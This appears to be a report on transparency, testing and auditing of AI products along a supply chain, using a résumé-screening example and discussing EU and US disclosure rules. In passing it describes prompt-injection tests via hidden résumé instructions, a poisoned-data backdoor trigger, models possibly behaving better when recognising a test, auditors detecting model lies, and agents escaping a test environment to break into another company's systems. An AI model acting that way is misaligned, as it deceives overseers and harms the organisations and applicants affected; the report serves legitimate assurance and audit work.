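A software firm that builds an agent on someone else's model makes its own design decisions and tends to disclose little about their safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents. It relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the agents.

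They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 items (17%), and none for 135 of the 240 items about safety and social impact (56%). The builders of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about testing by anyone else. Agents for businesses, the group closest to the hiring product, had the largest share of missing safety information, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

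Most of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety reports on their models. These reports do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a builder adds later, and Staufer and colleagues note that these additions help determine whether an agent behaves safely. Only four agents had their own safety report, and all four came from these three companies.

A builder that publishes no test results may still have run the tests. HubSpot, for example, states that a security company tried to break into its Breeze agents, but publishes neither the method nor the results. A business customer might get them by asking. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

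The people an agent interacts with may know the least. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally leave it to those businesses to tell people.

### What developers cannot see

Model developers, in turn, often do not know how people use their models. The Cen map shows 852 organisations within two supply links of OpenAI, counting only relationships in public documents. OpenAI may know its direct customers, but it has no contract with most of their customers.

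A developer may therefore score low on usage data in the Transparency Index either because it withholds the information or because it lacks it. IBM and Writer, two of the most transparent companies in the index, say that businesses using their models do not tell them how much they use the models or for what. A developer may even lack facts about its own training. If it rented the computers, only the cloud host may know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues generally give a point to a developer that says it lacks such information and names the company that has it.

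Developers see more when they run the product themselves. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude. OpenAI controls both the model and the software in ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot sees less because its business customers configure its Breeze agents, and it cannot anticipate everything customers will do with them. Those customers cannot inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product in which neither side fully sees the other's contribution.

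The developer in the hiring example may test its model for racial bias in general, but it can't know that one employer stops reading after 40 résumés or that a good candidate was number 112. Giving developers access to every prompt would provide some of this information but reduce the applicants' privacy. A software firm could instead report the type of use, the number of people affected and any serious errors to the developer without sharing any résumés.

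### The case for secrecy

Some of developers' reasons for withholding information are good. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help attackers poison it. Research on poisoning gives this some support. Graf and colleagues could work out which web pages would pass the filters for Dolma 3 because its makers had documented the filters, and an attacker could do the same. Publishing the exact rules of a filter against hidden instructions would also help people write instructions that get past it.

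Google also argues that facts that seem harmless separately may be revealing together. It declines to publish the amount of computation it used because a competitor could combine that figure with the model's architecture and a summary of its data to infer how Google works. Attackers might use the same facts to reverse-engineer the model and find weaknesses. For 27 of the 100 questions, the index records Anthropic as saying that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property.

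Developers also have less sympathetic motives for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose them to claims from customers. These motives are understandable, but they give an employer no reason to accept the risk on the developer's behalf.

The scores also suggest that companies have considerable choice over how much they disclose. IBM earned every available point on how it built its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends more on how much each company prioritises it than on incentives across the industry. That conclusion may understate the role of incentives. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a competitor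 would learn less of value from its methods than from those behind a leading model. IBM's openness shows that disclosure is possible, but Google could have more to lose from it.

Wan and colleagues have a stronger reply to the security objection. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclose how they protect their models against theft, though one might expect them to be most secretive about this. A general description of a safeguard can reassure customers without helping an attacker much. The risk depends on the level of detail, so security is a poor reason for refusing to disclose anything about a subject.

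Most of what the employer needs to know also has little to do with the secrets that developers have most reason to protect. A software firm could state that its product has not been tested on Polish certificates, or that it changed models on 3 March, without revealing how any model was trained. Known weaknesses are harder to disclose because some of them would help attackers, but a supplier can describe those to customers or an independent auditor in confidence. Secrecy has no bearing on faults that nobody has found. It can justify withholding exact data sources, filter rules and details of a model's design from the public, but it is a weak excuse for withholding version changes, test results or a product's ordinary limits from the people who rely on the product.

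### What the employer can and cannot see

If the warehouse supervisor complains and the employer tries to find out why she scored 61, it has only her application, the list of skills, and the reasons the product gave for the score. It depends on companies further up the supply chain to answer most other questions.

| Question | Who could answer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How many applications did the recruiter read? | Employer | None, if the employer kept records |
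| Did the model receive her employment dates? | Software firm | Secrecy |
| Which version of the model produced the score? | Software firm or cloud host | Missing records, changes without notice |
| Which career patterns were common in the training data? | Model developer | Secrecy, and no contract with the employer |
| Does the model mark people down for career gaps? | Perhaps nobody yet | The developer may not have tested for it |
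| Do the software firm's instructions make this worse? | Perhaps nobody yet | The effect appears only in the complete product |

The recruiter may know less than the employer. The employer's purchasing department might have the supplier's documents, while the recruiter has a score, a short paragraph and the words "moderate match". Unless someone explains that the score comes from a general-purpose model, the recruiter could reasonably assume that it comes from a study of successful warehouse managers.

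The employer also has information that the other companies lack. It can see who was rejected and, over time, compare the scores of the people it hired with how well they did the job. The software firm would need that information to discover that its product undervalues people who have been carers, but it may never receive it unless the employer thinks to send it.

If the supervisor complains six months later, her case is harder because the cloud host may have retired the version that scored her and the software firm may have rewritten its instructions. Jankov and Piernot warn that without version records and change logs, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a disputed result. The software firm could run her résumé through the current product and get a 74, but neither company would know whether the old score had been a mistake.

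## What testing from outside can reveal

The employer in the hiring example can submit résumés of its own and study the scores without its suppliers' help. This is *output testing*, which judges a whole system by its responses. *Component testing* checks a system's parts separately, such as its filters or document search, and a deployer can rarely do it without the system builder's help.

### Choosing the risks and the pass mark

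Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out a procedure for both kinds of testing in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The voluntary guidelines focus on tests before a product is released. They cover five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content such as hate speech, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are designed to override a product's safeguards.

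The tester first lists the ways people will use the product and asks which of the five risks could cause serious harm. Recruiters are unlikely to ask a hiring product how to build a bomb, so the employer might run only a short check for undesirable content and test mainly for inaccuracy and bias.

The tester then sets a pass mark for each risk. IMDA advises doing this before the tests, so that nobody can lower the standard to fit the results. For the worst failures, such as terrorist material, the product must pass every test. For others, the tester can compare the product with a person doing the same work, with its previous version or with the underlying model. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% of a chatbot's responses to be safe, but any harmful specialist advice must be investigated whatever the overall score. The employer in the example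 could have two experienced recruiters rate the same 200 résumés and require the product to agree with them about as often as they agree with each other.

### Testing the outputs

To test for inaccuracy, the tester writes questions with known answers. The tester splits long answers into separate claims and can then calculate *precision*, the share of the product's claims that are correct, and *completeness*, the share of the necessary claims that it included. The product should also decline questions outside its subject.

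For bias, IMDA describes two methods. *Parity testing* compares how well the product does on different groups, such as men and women. It requires a correct answer for every person in the test. Someone also has to choose a measure of fairness, because a product generally can't satisfy every measure at once. One measure is whether qualified candidates from each group are equally likely to be recommended. Another is whether a recommendation is equally reliable for each group. IMDA prefers the first measure when a person reviews the recommendations, since the reviewer can catch weak candidates. That measure also suits this employer, because a recruiter who reads only the top 40 résumés will never see a good candidate whom the product ranked too low.

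*Perturbation testing* changes a detail that should make no difference and checks whether the result changes. The detail may be explicit, such as sex, or an indirect clue, such as caring for a relative. For example, a tester could score the warehouse supervisor's résumé with and without her career gap. Both versions must show the same total experience, or a higher score might reflect two more years in a warehouse.

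The testing firm Asenion used a similar method on an interview-scoring tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company. It created fictional candidates of different sexes and races who all gave the same answers, then applied the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. The rule treats a success rate below 80% of the reference group's as a warning sign. For example, if 50% of the reference group and 30% of another group succeed, the ratio is 60%, which is below the threshold. A test with identical answers can detect whether a tool reacts to a candidate's stated sex or race, but not whether it marks down the way some groups tend to speak.

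Tests for undesirable content usually start from a standard set of prompts. The public part of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories. *Red teaming*, in which people or programs look for weaknesses, can add longer conversations. A product could pass all of these tests by refusing everything, so the tester also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as summarising a weapons instructor's résumé.

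A tester can check for leaks by planting an invented piece of data, called a *canary phrase*, where the product might find it, and then trying to extract it. For example, the employer could add a fictitious applicant to one vacancy, then log in to an account that should only have access to another vacancy and ask the product for her phone number.

Some adversarial prompts come directly from a user, and others are prompt injections. To test whether a product is vulnerable to injection, the tester hides an instruction in a document, such as a résumé, then makes an ordinary request and sees whether the product follows the hidden instruction.

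IMDA lists general benchmarks for the other three risks, though some were still in development in January. It lists none for biased decisions or data leakage. A bias benchmark would need an agreed view of which differences between people should count, and this depends on the decision. The ability to lift heavy boxes may matter for a warehouse job but not for an accounting job. A leakage benchmark would need to include requests for the particular data that the product can reach, and its writers would need to know who may see that data. A bank's chatbot may properly give a customer's account number to the bank's staff but not to the public. The employer therefore has to write these tests itself or pay someone else to do it.

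### Testing the components and reading the results

A tester can check a component alone, or switch it off and see how the whole product changes. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of a search assistant on Singapore Airlines' website. The airline and Resaro, a testing firm, assembled 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions, altered with misspellings or synonyms.

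Resaro first compared the assistant's final answers with the correct ones, claim by claim. It then checked whether the search had found the necessary documents, whether it had found irrelevant ones, and whether the answer relied on the documents found. If an answer about visas is wrong, these checks can show whether the search missed the right page or the model did not use it. The first problem needs a better search, and the second might need clearer instructions.

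Component tests can also find faults in a product even when its answers are correct. IMDA gives the example of a product that retrieves irrelevant documents and still answers correctly, perhaps because the model had learned the answer in training. The product might fail when the facts change.

A total score needs further analysis before anyone relies on it. A product that is right 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous. IMDA recommends dividing results by group or subject, repeating at least some tests because answers vary, and reading the failures. Sometimes the test is at fault. Many testers use a second language model to grade the answers, and it may misapply the instructions or grade long answers too highly, so people need to check a sample of its grades.

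### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, tried this kind of testing on real products. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations, called deployers, with 16 specialist testing firms. Five of the 17 had built their products for other businesses, so they were closer to the software firm in the hiring example than to the employer. Most of the products were for staff, and common tasks were summarising documents, answering questions from company files and extracting data.

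The deployers were most concerned about inaccuracy, breaches of the rules for their particular use, and unsafe content. Their worries were often very specific. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. Checkmate, a fact-checking service, feared that scammers would trick it into declaring their messages genuine. Standard benchmarks help little with such problems, and the testers used them for only five of the 17 products.

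The most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 projects, was finding or creating realistic test data. Even Changi General Hospital, which had historical patient records, needed experts to label some of them again. Five projects had trouble with slow or limited interfaces, and four struggled to get enough time from subject experts. In three, the same input produced different answers, which made the results hard to repeat.

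Testers also had limited access. Ten of the testing firms used their own platforms, but these were difficult to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. Instead, testers could reach some products through an API, or the deployer could send them anonymised records of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. In at least two cases, the deployer let the tester into a staging environment, a working copy separate from the live product. Confidentiality, security or privacy rules caused problems in five projects, sometimes by preventing testers from accessing system prompts or the product itself. In four projects, testers could not see what happened inside the product in enough detail.

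Most firms ran only a few hundred test cases, partly because deciding what to test took so much of the time. The AI Verify Foundation did not ask for the results, so the pilot provides good evidence of how hard testing is but none of how safe the 17 products were.

Singapore has run a successor scheme since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, meant to make benchmark and red-teaming results easier to reproduce and compare.

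### What a clean test proves

Even a few hundred tests without a failure cannot rule out a low failure rate. If a product fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a failure rate as high as *p* is hard to reconcile with a clean result. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/*n*.

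| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can find common faults but are far too small to show that a serious fault is rare.

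The pilot report and the Starter Kit both underestimate the number of tests needed. They state that about 10,000 prompts can detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. But 10,000 independent prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

The 3/*n* bound also depends on assumptions that real tests often break, such as that the tests are independent. For Fourtitude's chatbots, the testing firm AIDX generated 680 adversarial prompts from 68 original questions. If the chatbots had passed all 680, the formula would give a bound of 0.4%. But if versions of the same question tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to what 68 independent tests would provide, and the bound is about 4%.

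The tests must also resemble real use. If only 30 of the employer's 3,000 test résumés list a Polish apprenticeship certificate and the tests find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for applicants in general but 10% for those with the certificate. The bound does not apply to red teaming, because red teamers search for failures and do not sample uses at random.

Testing from outside can also miss rare triggers. Suppose poisoned training data makes a model give a perfect score to any résumé containing an odd phrase. A test with 3,000 ordinary résumés will probably never include that phrase, so a clean result does not protect against an attacker who knows it.

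The bound does not carry over to a new version of the model either. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, the system prompt or the product's design. Since suppliers may change a model without notice, the employer could also submit the same 100 résumés every month and compare the scores with earlier ones.

Finally, the grader has to recognise failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, or more if the failures it misses are of one particular kind.

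### More access than outputs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors should see more than outputs. They say that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system whose workings the auditor cannot see. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't study the filters separately from the model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the fault behind them.

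| Access | What it adds | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Failure rates and differences between groups on the chosen inputs | The cause, and failures that no test triggers |
| Components | Which part failed, and right answers reached the wrong way | What the model learned in training |
| Weights and internal activity | Better searches for inputs that cause failure, and signs of hidden knowledge | Where a fault came from |
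| Training records | Links between faults and particular data or decisions | How the finished product behaves in use |

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, which is often much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back. Internal activity may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues argue that being unable to tell the user's politics from the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence against the suspicion than any number of balanced answers. They acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

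In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an audit needs output testing at a minimum. It works on any kind of model, it exposes fewer secrets, and they consider its results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. UK AISI could not rule this out for the newer Claude models. But Cen and Alur are right that an auditor who had complete training records but could not query the system would still be guessing about its behaviour.

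The two papers are compatible, since output access can be necessary without being sufficient. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each further kind of access helps an auditor by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

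More access reduced the average error in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditor was large enough to use them. The gap is a property of the outputs, so seeing more outputs is the obvious way to measure it.

Access mattered far more when the auditor had to detect a developer that dishonestly answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Seeing a model's internal layers also helped auditors recognise lies by four large language models. Auditors that saw one layer reached an average area under the curve of 0.92 with only 100 conversations, while those that saw none reached 0.90 with 3,000. Auditors with the most data and access scored 0.99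 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

The fairness result comes from very simple models with five inputs, so it may not hold for a language model that reads résumés. Still, it suggests that an employer worried about bias should ask the software firm for permission to run many more test résumés before asking for the weights. But an auditor who suspects the firm of faking its answers needs to see inside the system.

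Outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or a view of a model's internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They also often have days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

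Casper and colleagues suggest two ways to keep models and trade secrets from leaking during an audit. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's own computers, so that they never hold a copy of the weights, or they could work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors often do.

### What a deployer can test better than the developer

A developer is much better placed than an employer to look for poisoned data, suppressed dangerous abilities and very rare failures, because it has the weights and the training records and can run millions of queries. The employer has the advantage of knowing what the product is for.

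At Changi General Hospital, a general measure of summary quality might have given every fact in a medical report the same weight. The AI Verify Foundation points out that leaving the number of polyps out of a colonoscopy report could make the summary useless. A doctor would know this, but a model developer might not think to test for it. The employer in the hiring example similarly knows which foreign certificates its applicants hold and what the job requires. It can test whether the product leaks company files, follows company policies and resists instructions hidden in the documents the company receives.

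The employer can also judge how much an error matters. Suppose a perturbation test shows that a career gap lowers a score by four points. The software firm might reasonably consider that small, but the employer can check how many applicants ranked just below its recruiter's cut-off would have had their applications read if they had scored four points higher.

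## What documents and contracts pass along the chain

The employer in the hiring example can test whether the product marks people down for a career gap, but testing won't show which languages were common in the training data, when the model last changed or what faults other customers have reported. The employer depends on its suppliers for that information, and they may not provide it unless a law or contract requires them to.

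### What a useful disclosure contains

A vendor might describe its product as "rigorously tested for accuracy and bias", which gives an employer nothing to act on. Suppose the software firm sent this note instead:

- Tested use: ranking English-language résumés for warehouse and office jobs, where a recruiter reads at least the top half.
- Known failures: a career gap of more than a year lowers the score by about four points.
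- Version: release 4.2, running on the model version that the cloud host has offered since 3 March.
- Limits of the evidence: 3,000 test résumés, only 30 of which listed a foreign certificate.
- Changes since the tests: new instructions to the model on 10 May, not yet retested.

The employer could act on every line. It planned to read 40 of the 300 applications, well outside the tested use, so it could read more or ask for another test. It could have a recruiter look at every applicant with a long gap, whatever the score. It would know that 30 résumés are too few to conclude much about Polish certificates. If someone complained later, it could check whether the same version had produced the score. The last line is a warning that the other four may be out of date.

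A firm's list of known failures means little unless the firm also states the limits of its evidence, because an empty list could mean that the firm searched hard and found no failures or that it didn't look.

### Model cards, system cards and component inventories

A *model card* describes a model, usually with its intended uses and some test results. A *system card* describes a whole product, including its instructions, tools and filters. Companies use these names loosely, so some "system cards" mostly describe a model. A *component inventory* lists a product's parts and suppliers, including the model, its version and the tools.

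*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends model cards and system cards for reporting risks to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. It also recommends that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. Under this guidance, developers may leave security weaknesses out of the public version, especially if auditors can see them.

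| Document | What a deployer could decide from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Whether to avoid products whose model is weak in a language it needs, or whose developer forbids the intended use | How the model behaves inside the product |
| System card | Whether the tested use resembles its own, and which safeguards it must add | Whether the results hold for its own applicants |
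| Component inventory | Whether a newly discovered fault affects its product, and whether two products share a model | Whether any of the parts work well |

When buying an agent, the employer would learn most from a system card, but Staufer and colleagues found that few agents have their own safety report.

An inventory becomes more useful when something goes wrong. If a developer announces that one version of its model contains a backdoor, an employer with an inventory can check within minutes whether its product uses that version. An inventory can also show that two products share a weakness, for example when an employer buys a second screening tool to check the first but both send résumés to the same model. Some recruitment software firms publish lists of their suppliers, which is a start, but a supplier's name is not enough to identify a model version.

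### What model developers must tell builders

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own legal duties. Because the developer's duty does not depend on a contract, the software firm in the hiring example could ask the model developer for the documentation directly, even though it buys access from the cloud host.

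*Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, size and licence, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list has no entry for known failures or test results. Developers must document their test results, but only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request. A software firm could reasonably argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how the model fails, but a specific entry on the list would be easier to enforce.

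*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts prepared for the European Commission, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its documentation form marks who should receive each item. Builders receive the model's name and versions, its intended uses, broad categories of training data, a description of how the developer processed the data, and the names of any general-purpose models that the developer modified to make this one.

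Several items that would help the software firm go only to the authorities. One is the general description of the training data, including its languages and regions, from which the firm might have foreseen the problem with Polish certificates. Others are the steps the developer took against bias in the data and the reasons for its main training choices. Evidence that the model is authentic also goes only to the authorities, although builders are the ones who might buy a substitute.

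Developers that sign the code also promise to answer builders' further questions, normally within 14 days, if the builders need the answers to understand the model or comply with the law. Developers can still protect trade secrets. They must update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the warehouse supervisor complained after the cloud host had retired the model, the software firm could still ask for the model's documentation, but could not use it to reproduce her score.

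Developers do not have to provide this documentation for open-source models if they publish the parameters, architecture and information on use. This exemption does not cover the most advanced models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the rules took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed.

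### Extra duties for high-risk systems

The Act has further rules for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. An employer that used a general office assistant to rank applicants could become a provider this way, and would then need information that only the assistant's original provider has.

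Article 25(2) already required the original provider to cooperate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation that is detailed enough to assess whether the system complies with the law
- the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, for example for testing.

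This goes further than the minimum list in Annex XII because it names failures explicitly. But the original provider does not have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is arguably fair, since a company that forbids a use should not have to support it. However, a provider can easily add such a sentence to its terms of service, and an employer that overlooked it would take on a provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

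Article 25(4) covers suppliers whose products become part of a high-risk system. The system's provider and each supplier must agree in writing on the information, access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended text names AI models, alongside tools, services, components and processes. It exempts suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under an open-source licence, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by a fine.

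| Duty | Who must inform whom | Main exemption | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Model developer informs firms building on its model | Open-source models, except the most advanced | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(2) | Original provider informs the company that made the system high-risk | Providers that clearly ruled out high-risk use | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
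| Article 25(4) | Supplier informs the provider of a high-risk system, by written agreement | Open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models | Same dates as Article 25(2) |

Many existing products will remain exempt from the rules on high-risk systems for longer. If a product is on the market before the start date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the seller can keep supplying new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A software firm that launched its hiring product in November 2027 and then left the design unchanged could not rely on Article 25(4) to get information from its suppliers. Replacing the model might end this grace period if it counts as a significant design change.

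### Direct agreements or a chain of them

Article 25(4) is unclear about how information should pass through a longer supply chain. Schnurr compares two arrangements. In a direct arrangement, every supplier has its own agreement with the provider of the high-risk system, so the software firm in the example would sign one with the cloud host and another with the model developer. In a link-by-link arrangement, the developer informs the host, and the host passes the information on to the software firm.

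Schnurr reads the law as favouring direct agreements but considers them impractical in a long chain, because a software firm can't sign an agreement with a company it can't identify. He recommends passing information from each company to the next through existing contracts.

He also proposes that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services. Suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms, as original providers can under Article 25(2). Those terms would not release a supplier that had such a contract and had either advertised its product for high-risk uses or known about the use and accepted it.

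When information passes link by link, every company in between can lose some of it. Suppose each company passes on 80% of the relevant facts it has. With a direct agreement, the software firm would receive 80% of what the developer knows. If the information went through the host, the firm would receive 80% of 80%, or 64%, and the employer would receive about 51%. In general, if each of *n* links passes on a share *q*, the share that reaches the end is *q*ⁿ.

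The losses would also be systematic. A cloud host that doesn't know the software firm's customers receive Polish certificates might leave out a remark about vocational qualifications as a minor detail. Questions would also take longer to answer. If the developer and the host each took two weeks to reply, the software firm would wait four weeks.

Binding only direct suppliers creates a bigger problem. In the hiring example, the host has a contract with the software firm, so it would have to cooperate. The developer has a contract only with the host, which is not the provider of the high-risk system. Article 25(4) would therefore not oblige the developer to share any information, and the host could not pass on information it never received. Schnurr acknowledges that the law largely does not address these earlier links, which depend on each supplier's own contracts, and asks for official guidance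 on them.

Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the developer to give the software firm basic documentation even without a contract. But that documentation need not list specific failures, and the article does not cover companies that supply only data or tools. Schnurr suggests that suppliers who provide or integrate data might report any gaps they have found and the results of bias tests. Under his proposal, the software firm would have a right to this information only from its direct suppliers.

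The proposal therefore makes sense for a search engine that an agent happens to consult, since nobody could have negotiated an agreement in advance. It is less convincing for the model, which probably affects the score more than anything else the firm buys. Schnurr suggests that a provider should be able to ask more about components that have more influence on the system's risks. By the same reasoning, the model developer should answer to the software firm even if the firm gets the model through a cloud host. If legislators don't want to require this, the host's contract could oblige the developer to supply a fixed list of facts and the host to forward them unedited.

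Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. CERRE, the think tank that published it, says the companies are not responsible for its contents. Microsoft hosts other companies' models and sells products built on them, so it could benefit from narrower duties for suppliers. This possible interest is not a reason to dismiss Schnurr's arguments.

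### Public, private or through a third party

Information that a supplier can publish does not have to pass through every company in the chain. Schnurr suggests choosing among three channels based on how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish general facts, such as a component's purpose and main functions, and state which version they describe. It could give more sensitive facts, such as performance figures and test methods, directly to the customer under a confidentiality agreement. It could show the most sensitive facts, such as unpatched security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check them without passing them on.

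The third channel has disadvantages for the customer. If an auditor confirmed that the developer had tested its model for bias against carers and found nothing serious, the software firm would have to trust the auditor's idea of "serious", which might not include a four-point penalty. The channel may also fail to satisfy Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to inform the provider of the high-risk system itself. Schnurr thinks a contract could bring in a private third party, but expects that suppliers would need official guidance before they could meet their duty by informing a regulator instead.

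A customer can ask for facts it knows it needs, for example when it investigates a complaint, but it can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. Schnurr therefore recommends that suppliers announce updates and new risks unprompted, as well as answer specific questions.

### The American labels for medical software

The United States introduced a more detailed disclosure rule for hospitals and is now withdrawing it. ONC (2024), the federal office that sets standards for health information technology, added requirements for decision-support tools to its certification programme for medical-records software. More than 96% of American hospitals use certified software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

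From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts called "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that these included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was intended for, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, and how well it performed. The list came closer than Annex XII to the software firm's imaginary note because it covered both failures and test results.

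ONC dropped a proposal to require the software to indicate clearly when attributes from other companies were unavailable, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A hospital using another company's tool might therefore have had to notice for itself that attributes were missing.

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish these "AI model cards", citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The wider proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of 26 October 2026 is significantly scaled back and removes only 14, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It still eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports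 in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the changes take effect 60 days after the rule's publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

The lack of demonstrated utility is a weak argument for abolishing the cards, because they had been compulsory for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. They may also have been more useful to the people who choose a hospital's software than to doctors treating patients, so a study of clinical benefits could miss much of their value.

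A label would not have prevented the problems with Epic's sepsis model. The model would still have done worse at Michigan Medicine than in Epic's own tests, however accurately Epic reported them. But a label could have told the hospital which patients' data Epic had used, giving it a reason to test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

### What a contract can add

Once the rule ends, a hospital that wants these facts from a reluctant vendor will have to negotiate for them. Contract terms on liability, warranties and changes also affect what a customer can do with the information it receives. Companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so it is hard to tell how common particular terms are or how often customers enforce them.

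A *liability cap* limits what a supplier must pay if something goes wrong. Suppose the employer pays €30,000 a year for the hiring product, and its contract caps the software firm's liability at one year's fees. If rejected applicants won €200,000 from the employer because of a fault that was entirely the software firm's, the employer could recover no more than €30,000 from the firm. The cap would also weaken the firm's financial reason to look for such faults. A higher cap for discrimination claims would help, although the firm might refuse it or charge more for the product.

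A *warranty* is a promise that gives the customer a remedy if it proves false. A supplier might promise that its product will work as its documentation describes, which is more useful to the customer when the documentation is specific. The employer can hold the software firm to a written statement that career gaps don't affect scores, but would struggle to show that "helps recruiters find talent" was false. Such warranties can therefore discourage suppliers from writing anything specific. One solution is for the contract to require particular disclosures, such as the five in the software firm's note, and for the supplier to warrant that they are accurate.

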